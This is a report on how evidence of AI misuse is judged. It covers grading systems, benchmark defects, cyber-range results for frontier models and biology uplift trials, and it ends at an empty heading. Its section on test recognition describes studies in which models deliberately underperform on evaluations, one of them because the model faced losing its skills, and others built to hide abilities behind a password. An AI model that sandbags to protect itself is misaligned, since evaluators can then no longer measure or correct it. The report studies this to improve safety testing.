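Analysts grade individual reports as well as final judgements. In the Admiralty system, which NATO forces and many police agencies use, a letter from A to F gives the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 gives the credibility of what it reported. A means a completely reliable source, E an unreliable one and F one that analysts cannot yet judge. A report gets a 1 if independent sources confirm it, a 5 if it looks improbable and a 6 if analysts cannot judge its truth. The two grades are separate because a source's general reliability does not determine whether a particular report is true.

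If a developer with a good record announces that its model has found fifty unknown software flaws, and nobody outside can check, the developer might get a B for reliability, but the claim gets no better than a 3 ("possibly true"). If an anonymous account posts a demonstration and three university groups reproduce it, the account stays at F while the claim rises to 1.

Confirmation counts only if it is independent. Ten newspapers that repeat a score from a system card are still one source. An outside firm that tests a model is only partly independent if the developer chose the settings, tools and hours. American analysts made a related mistake with Curveball, the informant on Iraq's supposed mobile laboratories. They worked from German reports of his interviews and could not judge him for themselves, but they found his story credible partly because it was so detailed.

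### What each kind of evidence can establish

Evidence about AI misuse comes in five main kinds. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest as evidence of real danger.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | Which attacks are plausible and which steps look hardest | How often an attack would succeed |
| Benchmark score | That a model can do a defined task under stated settings | That a person could use the ability in a harmful project |
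| Simulated attack | That a model can link many steps in a controlled environment | That the attack would work against alert defenders |
| Controlled trial with people | How much the model changed these participants' results on this task | The effect on other people, later models or the real harmful task |
| Documented incident | That someone used AI in an actual attack | How common such attacks are, or how the attacker would have done without AI |

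The ranking of evidence depends on the question. If a government wants to know whether AI made the difference, a good trial is better evidence than an incident, because an incident has no comparison group. For an attack that nobody has carried out, expert opinion may be most of the available evidence.

Vaccaro and colleagues cite a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organisation, in which experts differed widely over how much AI adds to biological risk. Developers also use experts to grade model answers. Google once had specialists judge whether its Gemini models accurately answered 50 adversarial questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, but this didn't test whether a reader could act on the answers. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, usually doesn't test this either, because the exercise ends once the harmful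 text appears.

Benchmarks are easy to repeat but often cover less than their names suggest. When Lukošiūtė and Swanda compared their 100 cyber questions with a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, they found no questions on getting into a network or moving between machines inside it, which are central parts of many intrusions. A benchmark can also test the wrong skill. Studies of AI phishing tend to measure how convincing the emails are, but the researcher Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that scammers write obviously suspicious messages on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply, in which case polished prose would not help them.

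Trials with people avoid many of these problems, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that existing ones, including trials by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, suffered from small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods. They also call for equivalence testing when researchers claim that a model is safe. Researchers first set the largest gain they would accept, such as a doubling of performance, and then check whether the whole plausible range of results lies below it. With that limit, a range of 0.8 to 1.6 times the unaided result supports the claim, but a range of 0.8 to 4 does not, even though both results would count as "no significant difference".

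Because trials can take months, Vaccaro and colleagues propose using them to calibrate cheaper tests. They would estimate the uplift U of a new model from its benchmark scores:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a score on a public benchmark, and each β shows how much uplift has changed with that score in earlier trials. Evaluators would then reserve human trials for spot checks and for models with a worrying forecast. This would make benchmark scores better evidence, but it needs many comparable trials because each model tested adds only one point to the fit. Forecasts would matter most for models with a new kind of skill, but the method could fail for those models.

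### Defects that lower the grade

Most published evidence comes from the company that sells the model, and even an honest company chooses which tests to run and which results to put in the summary. OpenAI's account of Astra breaking out of a hardened browser suggested great skill, but Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in tests by Irregular, an outside firm. A reader's view of the model would depend on which result they saw. Vaccaro and colleagues add that scores on safety benchmarks tend to rise as models become more generally capable, so a developer can present ordinary progress as progress in safety.

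Test settings matter as much as the questions. Astra used web search to reach its SecureBio score. OpenAI took eight weeks to correct the score, and until then no reader could have allowed for the effect of the search. Other settings, such as the number of attempts or the tools available, can matter more than web search.

Test questions can also leak into training data, so a model may remember an answer instead of working it out. OpenAI had this worry about ExploitBench. Astra's 100% score on that test also has the problem of saturation, since a much better model would get the same score.

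Simulated attacks often have no live defenders, and how much that matters depends on the attack. Astra took 29 hours to break out of the browser, but a criminal could do the same work unseen on a private copy, so the lack of defenders hardly weakens that result. An attacker who spent 29 hours moving through a hospital's network could set off an alarm at any step. For that kind of attack, success in an undefended simulation is stronger evidence that the model knows the steps than that it could complete them undetected.

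A newer defect is the use of AI to grade tests. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn in the *Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations. People may then struggle to check that oversight. If the model that grades a test shares a blind spot with the model that takes it, running the test again will repeat the error.

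### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A model that recognises tests can sandbag on them and still show users its full ability.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models recognise tests. They used 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each one was to come from a test. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real exchange, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI found more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its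 predecessor.

Sandbagging can lower a model's score substantially. In 2024, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer multiplication questions. It got 99% right when it had no reason to do badly. When it had read in a document that its developers would remove its arithmetic skills if it scored above 50%, it got 34%, although nobody had told it to fail. The experiment gave the model an unusually clear motive, so it shows that sandbagging is possible but does not measure how often it happens in ordinary testing.

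Evaluators can check whether a model is holding back by reading its written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, although a model may not write such thoughts down. They can also compare its scores on dangerous and harmless questions of equal difficulty. A model that scores 90% on ordinary virology questions and 50% on dangerous ones is probably refusing or holding back.

Evaluators can also train the model briefly on the task. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that hid an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that training on a few good worked examples was often enough to bring the ability back. But the researchers had trained those models to hide it. A model that began sandbagging on its own might also resist the extra training. Bengio and colleagues consider such behaviour already a major practical problem for safety testing.

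### Reporting standards and outside checks

Chemical and biological evaluations now have a reporting standard. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed STREAM, short for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It asks a developer to explain:

- which threat the test relates to, and what score would count as worrying
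- how the developer wrote and marked the questions
- which version of the model took the test, with which tools and safeguards
- how much the scores varied, and how people did on the same questions
- how the results led to the conclusion, and what would have changed it

STREAM would have exposed the web-search problem in Astra's SecureBio score if OpenAI had noticed it. STREAM doesn't improve a poor test, and a developer can fill in every field for a saturated benchmark. Its first version also focuses on benchmarks, so it is less useful for laboratory trials, which will have to provide much of the stronger biological evidence.

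Replication goes further, because another team reruns the test and may get a different result. This is difficult in AI because the team needs the same version of the model, often without its usual safeguards, and the developer may have changed or withdrawn it. The team also needs the test questions, but publishing them lets them leak into training data. A trusted outside body can keep the questions private and be given access to the model, which is one reason Bengio and colleagues call for secure third-party access.

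Such bodies are still scarce. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, examined how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of advanced AI. Most did fairly well on institutions but worse on technical evaluation and on verifying that companies comply. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The study used only public information, so it may have missed confidential arrangements.

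### What the Paris signatories agreed

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty political leaders, AI executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. The Tribune's *AI poses real risks to collective security* reports that he said afterwards he had secured commitments "from everyone" on measures including better "independent, public assessment" of the most advanced models, but the text is more cautious.

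In Government.nl's version of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit unconditionally to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They commit to support qualified independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already admits outside testers therefore promises little new, and one that does not could argue that its existing practice is enough. In a broader clause, all signatories promise "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", but as part of complying with standards that national authorities set or recognise.

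The signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could make results from different companies comparable for the first time. But they did not define "non-sensitive", say who decides what qualifies, or set a date, and the text gives outside evaluators no right to publish results that a company wants to withhold.

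News summaries left out some of these conditions. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reported that developers had committed to facilitate evaluation by qualified independent experts, but omitted "where appropriate". The public version of the Iraq estimate had similarly left out its caveats.

The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments and ten companies. The Dutch government's later list added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, making nine governments, and omitted Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. The Canadian copy also omits "verification" from the areas that need immediate results, while the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes it.

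Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. She noted that it sets no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it is too weak. So far the signatories have only promised better evidence, and the first results in the repository will be a fairer test of the declaration than its wording.

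### Whether to wait for strong evidence

Better evidence takes time to gather, and new models keep arriving. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this an evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm.

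Lukošiūtė and Swanda give good reasons to distrust early alarm. Their main case is adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that AI systems misread them. A 2013 paper that drew attention to the problem has more than 18,000 citations, over 7,700 of them in work on this kind of attack. Yet they knew of no documented case of criminals using the mathematical versions of these attacks to cause harm in a working system. People who want to fool a camera tend to do something simpler, such as wearing a mask. A decade of effort that could have gone elsewhere was spent on a threat that was real in the laboratory but almost absent outside it.

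Their argument dates from January 2025 and is now somewhat weaker for cybersecurity. By July 2026, Bengio and colleagues were reporting that misuse incidents had grown "precipitously" and that new models had raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Finding flaws is not the same as attacking people, and defenders find them too, but it is now harder to believe that cyber capability has no effect outside the laboratory.

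The argument against waiting for real-world evidence mostly concerns rare catastrophes. Suppose the annual chance of an AI-assisted pandemic is constant. Ten years without one would still be compatible, at the usual 95% standard, with an annual chance of up to 26%, because a risk of that size produces ten such years about 5% of the time. Even a hundred years without one would lower the upper limit only to about 3%. The real chance also changes as models improve, so past years are even weaker evidence. Strong real-world evidence about this kind of harm could come only from the disaster itself.

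Vaccaro and colleagues likewise consider missing a dangerous model worse than a false alarm in trials. However, they propose accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing an effect of the size they worry about, which treats the two errors equally. Their limit on misses is stricter than the 20% that behavioural studies commonly accept, but a regulator who thought a miss was ten times worse than a false alarm would choose different figures.

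Much of the disagreement disappears once the kind of harm is clear. The World Internet Conference recommends quick response and containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast, and tests and thresholds before release for harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse. Pandemics belong in the second group and phishing in the first, because phishing victims are counted every year and a government that waits for the count can still correct its policy.

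The strength of evidence needed also depends on how much harm the precaution would do if it proved unnecessary. Weak evidence can justify limiting a new model to vetted users for three months while a trial runs, because a mistake would delay wider access by three months, but it is a poor basis for a permanent ban. With open weights, the larger risk lies in releasing them, because nobody can recall them. Critics can fairly object that temporary limits tend to stay in place, which is a reason to give each one an end date that can be extended only on new evidence.

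## Cyber capability measured by repeated tests

Cyberattacks are easier to test repeatedly than biological weapons because researchers can build a target on a computer, let a model attack it, and reset it for the next attempt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked AI hacking skills since 2023. Unlike a label such as "High", its results show how fast those skills are growing, but they depend heavily on the setup of each test.

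### How a cyber time horizon is built

A model's cyber time horizon is the length of hacking task that the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A model with an 80% time horizon of 30 minutes succeeds at about 80% of tasks that take an expert 30 minutes. The model itself may take more or less time.

The method appears in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a post from May 2026, and has four steps:

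1. AISI gives each task in a set of self-contained hacking exercises a human completion time. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours.
2. The model attempts every task. It can use at most 2.5 million tokens per task, which are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.
3. Analysts estimate how the model's success rate changes with the length of the task.
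4. They read off the length at which the estimated success rate is 80%.

A common way to do the third step is to fit a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes an expert, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls around that point. Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h × 0.25^(1/b). If h is two hours, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes when b is 1 and 7.5 minutes when b is 0.5. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in reliability, which matters in an attack with several steps. A model that succeeds 80% of the time at each of five steps completes all five 33% of the time.

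AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to tasks like those tested. Human time is a rough guide to difficulty, because models fail at some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. The longest tasks were also timed with the fewest experts.

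### Doubling times

To measure the pace of progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.8 at the slower pace and 5.9 at the faster one.

The February estimate depends little on any single model, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one was left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a nonprofit that measures time horizons for software work. METR uses different tasks, so the close agreement makes it less likely that the pace is due to AISI's choice of exercises.

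Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Doubling Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon every 4.7 months would give roughly 40 minutes by April. But Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted the token limit.

AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because it had run out of difficult tasks. A time horizon can only be estimated if the model fails often enough to show where its success rate drops below 80%. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The 4.7-month figure describes progress before Mythos Preview and probably understates the pace since then.

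### "The Last Ones"

The tasks behind the time horizon mostly test one skill at a time, while a real intrusion requires many skills in sequence. To test such a sequence, AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated computer network known as a cyber range. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the range simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

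The model starts with access to the network, so the test does not cover breaking in. The test's designers planted a route through the network using weaknesses common in business, such as unpatched software, faulty settings and reused passwords. A run counts as complete only if the model finishes all 32 steps. AISI also records how many steps the model completed, to distinguish near misses from early failures.

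The range has no security staff or defensive software, and the test doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms. An attack that any alert defender would notice therefore scores as well as a stealthy one. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had gained access to them.

The table lists complete runs with a budget of up to 100 million tokens. The last column gives the range of true success rates compatible with each result.

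| Model | Result published | Reported by | Complete runs | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | April 2026 | AISI | 0 of 5 | 0–52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | AISI | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | AISI | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | AISI | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | OpenAI | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
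| GPT-5.5 | 30 April 2026 | AISI, through Axios | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | AISI | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | AISI | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

GPT-5.5 appears three times because the published results differ. OpenAI reported in its system card that AISI had seen one complete run in ten, and the web version of the card still had that figure at the end of May. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported two in ten, based on AISI's announcement of 30 April. AISI reported three in ten in a post in May. None of these sources gives a reason for the change. AISI may have tested different versions of the model, since OpenAI had given it two, run more attempts, or rescored the old ones. The difference would matter for any safety rule that takes effect after a set number of completions.

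### What ten attempts can show

An exact 95% interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, leaves out true success rates that would make the observed result very unlikely. For a model that fails every time, the upper limit is the rate p at which n failures in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.025

With ten attempts, p is about 31%. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never completed the range, but that does not show that they couldn't. A model that succeeds one time in five will fail all ten attempts in about 11% of such tests.

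The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview, which completed 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 attempts, overlap between 26% and 65%, but overlap alone does not settle whether the rates differ. By Fisher's exact test (a standard comparison for small counts), a gap at least this large would occur about 37% of the time if both versions had the same true success rate. AISI may well be right that the newer version is stronger, especially since only that version completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", but the results on The Last Ones are weak evidence by themselves. The gap between Opus 4.6, with no completions, and the newer Mythos Preview, with six, is much more convincing, because one that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

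The same caution applies to claims that two models are equal. Axios described GPT-5.5 as nearly as good as Mythos Preview, partly because it had completed two of its ten attempts and Mythos Preview had completed three of ten. Axios also had evidence that GPT-5.5 did better on a range of shorter hacking tasks. But the ten-attempt results cannot show that the models are equally capable, because they are also compatible with true success rates of 5% for GPT-5.5 and 60% for Mythos Preview. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 60% one, AISI would need about 42 attempts with each model.

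Counting completed steps can show progress that a count of complete runs could miss. Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and the earlier Mythos Preview completed 22. This suggests progress, although later steps may be harder than earlier ones.

Some reporting methods don't show how often a model succeeds. OpenAI gives a model 16 attempts at each of its 15 simulated attacks and counts a single success as a pass. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts at an attack has a 56% chance of passing, so a pass does not mean that an attacker could rely on the model. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 attacks. GPT-5.4 passed 11, one fewer than the older GPT-5.3-Codex, but luck could easily explain that difference.

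### Why the test budget must stay fixed

A model with more tokens can explore more routes, recover from mistakes and test its ideas. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of larger token budgets on seven benchmarks, including The Last Ones and a set of 71 shorter hacking tasks. On the five benchmarks that did not involve hacking, the researchers gave models between ten and a thousand times the usual budget. Larger budgets substantially improved results in hacking, advanced mathematics and other fields, and newer models usually made better use of the extra tokens.

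Trends in test scores can mislead if the token budget changes between tests. Suppose an old model completes a cyber range in 20% of attempts with 10 million tokens and 25% with 100 million, while a new model completes it in 25% and 60%. The new model is 5 points better at the small budget and 35 points better at the large one. Comparing the old model's small-budget score with the new model's large-budget score gives a gain of 40 points, but part of that gain comes from the extra tokens.

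A fixed budget avoids this mistake, but a low one can hide progress. AISI accepts that its 2.5-million-token limit understates what models can do, but keeps it so that scores remain comparable. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so even the larger budget did not show how far it could get.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting success across a wide range of budgets and comparing models at the same budgets. Results at low budgets are more relevant to petty criminals, and results at high budgets to states that can pay for long runs. The number of attempts also matters. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 66.7% of the time on a single attempt, but solved 90.5% of the tasks at least once in five attempts. The five-attempt figure is more relevant to an attacker who can retry without being noticed, and the single-attempt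 figure to one who may get only one chance.

### A harder range

By December 2026 AISI had a much harder test. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route through it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the simulated company does sensitive research and keeps its office, management and research systems in separate parts of the network. The model had to obtain an administrator's credential for the research systems without any hints.

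GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and that an unrelated technical fault cut a twelfth short. The exact confidence intervals for these success rates are 74–100% and 72–100%, respectively. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had not seen models form and test their own hypotheses in this way on its earlier cyber ranges.

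The result also surprised AISI, which had spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest run took the five hours given in the headline, while the median was about 15 hours. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy"* reported that AISI had repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year and that progress had still exceeded them.

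But a mistake in the network's settings made the test easier than AISI intended. The models could reach protected internal systems from the start without first taking over the machines on the outside. The intervals account for chance variation between runs, but not for this error, which affected every run. They therefore estimate how often the models succeed when starting inside the network, and provide little evidence of how often they would succeed from outside. AISI plans to test both starting points in the next version.

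AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's built-in Windows protections. The range had automated security software, but nobody was there to respond to an attack. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks.

AISI had tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, so the test does not establish the conclusion in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the Astra models were far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. AISI would need to run the same models on its old and new ranges to compare results between them.

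Cost is probably not the main reason samples are small. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, so 42 runs would cost about $7,000. The median GPT-6 Astra run cost $429. This drop is also a useful indicator, because an attacker with a fixed budget could afford about two and a half times as many attempts with the newer model.

### Other measures of hacking skill

Capture-the-flag challenges are the oldest of the common tests. A model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. These challenges are easy to run and score, but they no longer separate the best models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that OpenAI's models improved from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November on these challenges. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had saturated OpenAI's professional-level set, and the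 company did not run it on the stronger GPT-5.5 Pro.

Tests on real flaws are closer to an attacker's work, but they measure different parts of it. In ExploitBench, the testers supply the flaw, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). When OpenAI runs CVE-Bench, the model must also find the flaw in a web application without seeing the program's code. OpenAI measures the average success rate of single attempts because repeated failures could alert a defender. Both tests use published flaws, which may be in a model's training data.

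Tests that look for unknown flaws in current software avoid that problem. In OpenAI's test of this kind, GPT-5.5 worked for days on widely used programs and found promising weaknesses, but did not turn any of them into a complete attack. Five months later, GPT-6 Astra produced complete attacks in OpenAI's laboratory trials. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that successful attacks cost less with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. These tests will take much longer to saturate than capture-the-flag sets, but they are harder to repeat because testers must keep the flaws secret until maintainers fix them, and a later model may then face different software.

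Even on a fixed set of challenges, the choice of score can change the apparent rate of progress. GPT-5.4 solved five of Irregular's 11 long attack scenarios at least once, and GPT-5.5 solved seven. The average success rate rose more sharply, from 9% to 26%, and the cost per success fell by a factor of 2.7. For someone planning an attack, these changes in reliability and cost may matter more than the two additional scenarios.

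Another approach is to count the money a model could steal. In December 2025 Anthropic published a study that used a simulated blockchain to test models' attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The models produced attacks worth $4.6 million against contracts that thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 also searched 2,849 newer contracts with no known flaws and found two new flaws worth $3,694. The GPT-5 search cost $3,476, so the result was barely profitable. Unlike success rates, this measure shows whether an attack would be worth a thief's money. However, one contract that holds a lot of money can outweigh hundreds that hold little, so the total can jump without much change in skill.

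### Whether the tests predict real attacks

The main objection to all these tests is that success in a simulation is weak evidence of success against a real organisation. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats The Last Ones as the best public proxy for the abilities described in companies' cyber thresholds, but not as a direct estimate of how often criminals would succeed. The usual reply is that a test can track changes in capability even if it misjudges the absolute level.

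That reply is sound as long as the rest of the attack stays the same. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting into a network and a 5% chance of avoiding detection long enough to finish. If a model's chance of completing the steps in between rises from 30% to 60%, the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises from 0.3% to 0.6%. The test score is a hundred times the real success rate, but both double.

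A higher score does not necessarily mean a greater threat if defenders improve at the same time. If they halve the chance of escaping detection, the whole attack is no more likely to succeed than before, despite the higher score. Once a model completes the range every time, its score cannot rise further, but the threat can still grow if the model gets better at breaking in or hiding. Developers may also train their models on similar exercises, which could raise scores more than it raises the ability to attack unfamiliar networks.

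A model's success rate also does not measure uplift, since a skilled gang may already be able to complete every step of The Last Ones without AI. Irregular's experts judged that GPT-5.5 could significantly help novices and moderately skilled attackers, and sometimes experts, but that its weakness in operational security, including staying hidden, would limit it in real attacks. Their assessment did not come from a trial with a comparison group.

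The tests may exaggerate or understate the danger, depending on how well the target is defended. Peter Haigh, a senior technical official at the NCSC, cautioned that the Zero Energy results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. If a company runs old software and nobody monitors its systems, the lack of defenders in the test makes little difference, and a success on Zero Energy may understate how easily a model could get in.

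The largest remaining gap in these tests is detection. One of OpenAI's 15 scenarios temporarily locks the model out if it sets off too many defences at once. GPT-5.5 passed it after two earlier models had failed, but a pass required only one success in 16 attempts, and the defences were automated rules. In April AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, but Zero Energy still had nobody responding to the attack. A version with a working security team would show how many of the Astra models' successes depended on the lack of a response.

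## Biological misuse capability: knowledge tests and laboratory trials

Biological misuse is harder to track than hacking. Making a weapon would take weeks of physical work, so a test on a computer covers only part of the task. Real attempts are too rare to reveal a trend. The decisive experiment would have volunteers try to make a weapon with an AI model's help, but that would be a crime and could cause a disaster.

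The shortage of evidence makes it harder for researchers to set limits on risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies the same method for estimating expected harm to cyber and biology. It gives a very uncertain figure for cyber and none for biology, because there was too little evidence to support one.

Researchers therefore rely on safer substitutes. They give models written questions about laboratory work, watch people solve problems at a computer with and without AI, and run laboratory trials in which people carry out harmless experiments. The laboratory trials come closest to the real threat, but they take so long that very few exist.

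### Question sets

The best-known question set is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Jasper Götting of SecureBio and colleagues published in April 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which describe practical laboratory problems and exclude explicitly hazardous material. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while the best model scored 43.8%. That model was OpenAI's o3, which outperformed 94% of the virologists, according to METR (2026).

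Strict marking explains much of the virologists' low score. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Someone who judges each of seven statements correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, gets the question right only 21% of the time (0.8⁷). At 92% per statement, this rises to 56%. A score near 20% therefore does not mean that virologists know only a fifth of their subject, and a modest improvement in knowledge can more than double the score.

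Open-weight models now score at least as high as o3 did, although on a different set of questions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares 13 open-weight models on the 107 questions that need no pictures in a revised VCT. GLM-5.2 scored highest at 56.4%, Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 52%, and experts scored 21.1%. On a companion test about human pathogens, all 13 models beat the experts' reference score.

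A low score on a biology knowledge test used to be reassuring, because a model that knows less than experts probably cannot replace them. METR points out that developers can no longer make this argument, since models now beat experts on most biology tests. The VCT is not saturated, as the best of these models still gets more than 40% of its questions wrong, but it is no longer useful for ruling out danger. A high score could never establish danger by itself, because the test involves no laboratory work.

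Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited" despite these scores, meaning that Beam does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Those models also beat the experts, and the rating does not measure how dangerous the whole group has become.

Models score lower when the questions look more like research. In *LABBench2* (2026), a harder successor to the biology benchmark LAB-Bench, models had to write their own answers and often find the relevant paper or file. Their accuracy was between 26% and 46% lower than on the original. OpenAI raised a similar concern in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026), which introduced 100 routine laboratory tasks. Tests based on charts from scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images that are common in daily laboratory work.

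*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a different test with a similar name, gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects up to the point where the scientists had to choose their next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. With only 20 tasks and one attempt at each, the margins of error are about seven or eight points either way. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A trained biologist might be able to supply such a hint, but a novice probably could not.

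### Trials at a computer

The first trials with people found little benefit from AI. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI study of 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet on tasks related to creating biological threats. In an exercise by RAND, an American research organisation, teams with and without AI produced attack plans of similar viability. Both studies used models now several generations old.

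Newer trials show much larger gains. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours to work on difficult biology problems with either mid-2025 models or the internet alone. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Across all eight sets of tasks, Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

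The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer instead of the percentage. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. The gain is still large, but ten people answered all the multiple-choice and short written questions, so the VCT result depends heavily on how those ten used the models.

AI did not help on one long virology task, where the average score was 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper for that task, which they suspect removed the need to search the literature, where AI might have helped most. On many tasks, the models working alone also beat novices with AI, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

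AI can help experts too. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a planning trial with 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with AI earned 64% of the available score on average, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. However, the graders did not consider even the best plans fully viable.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

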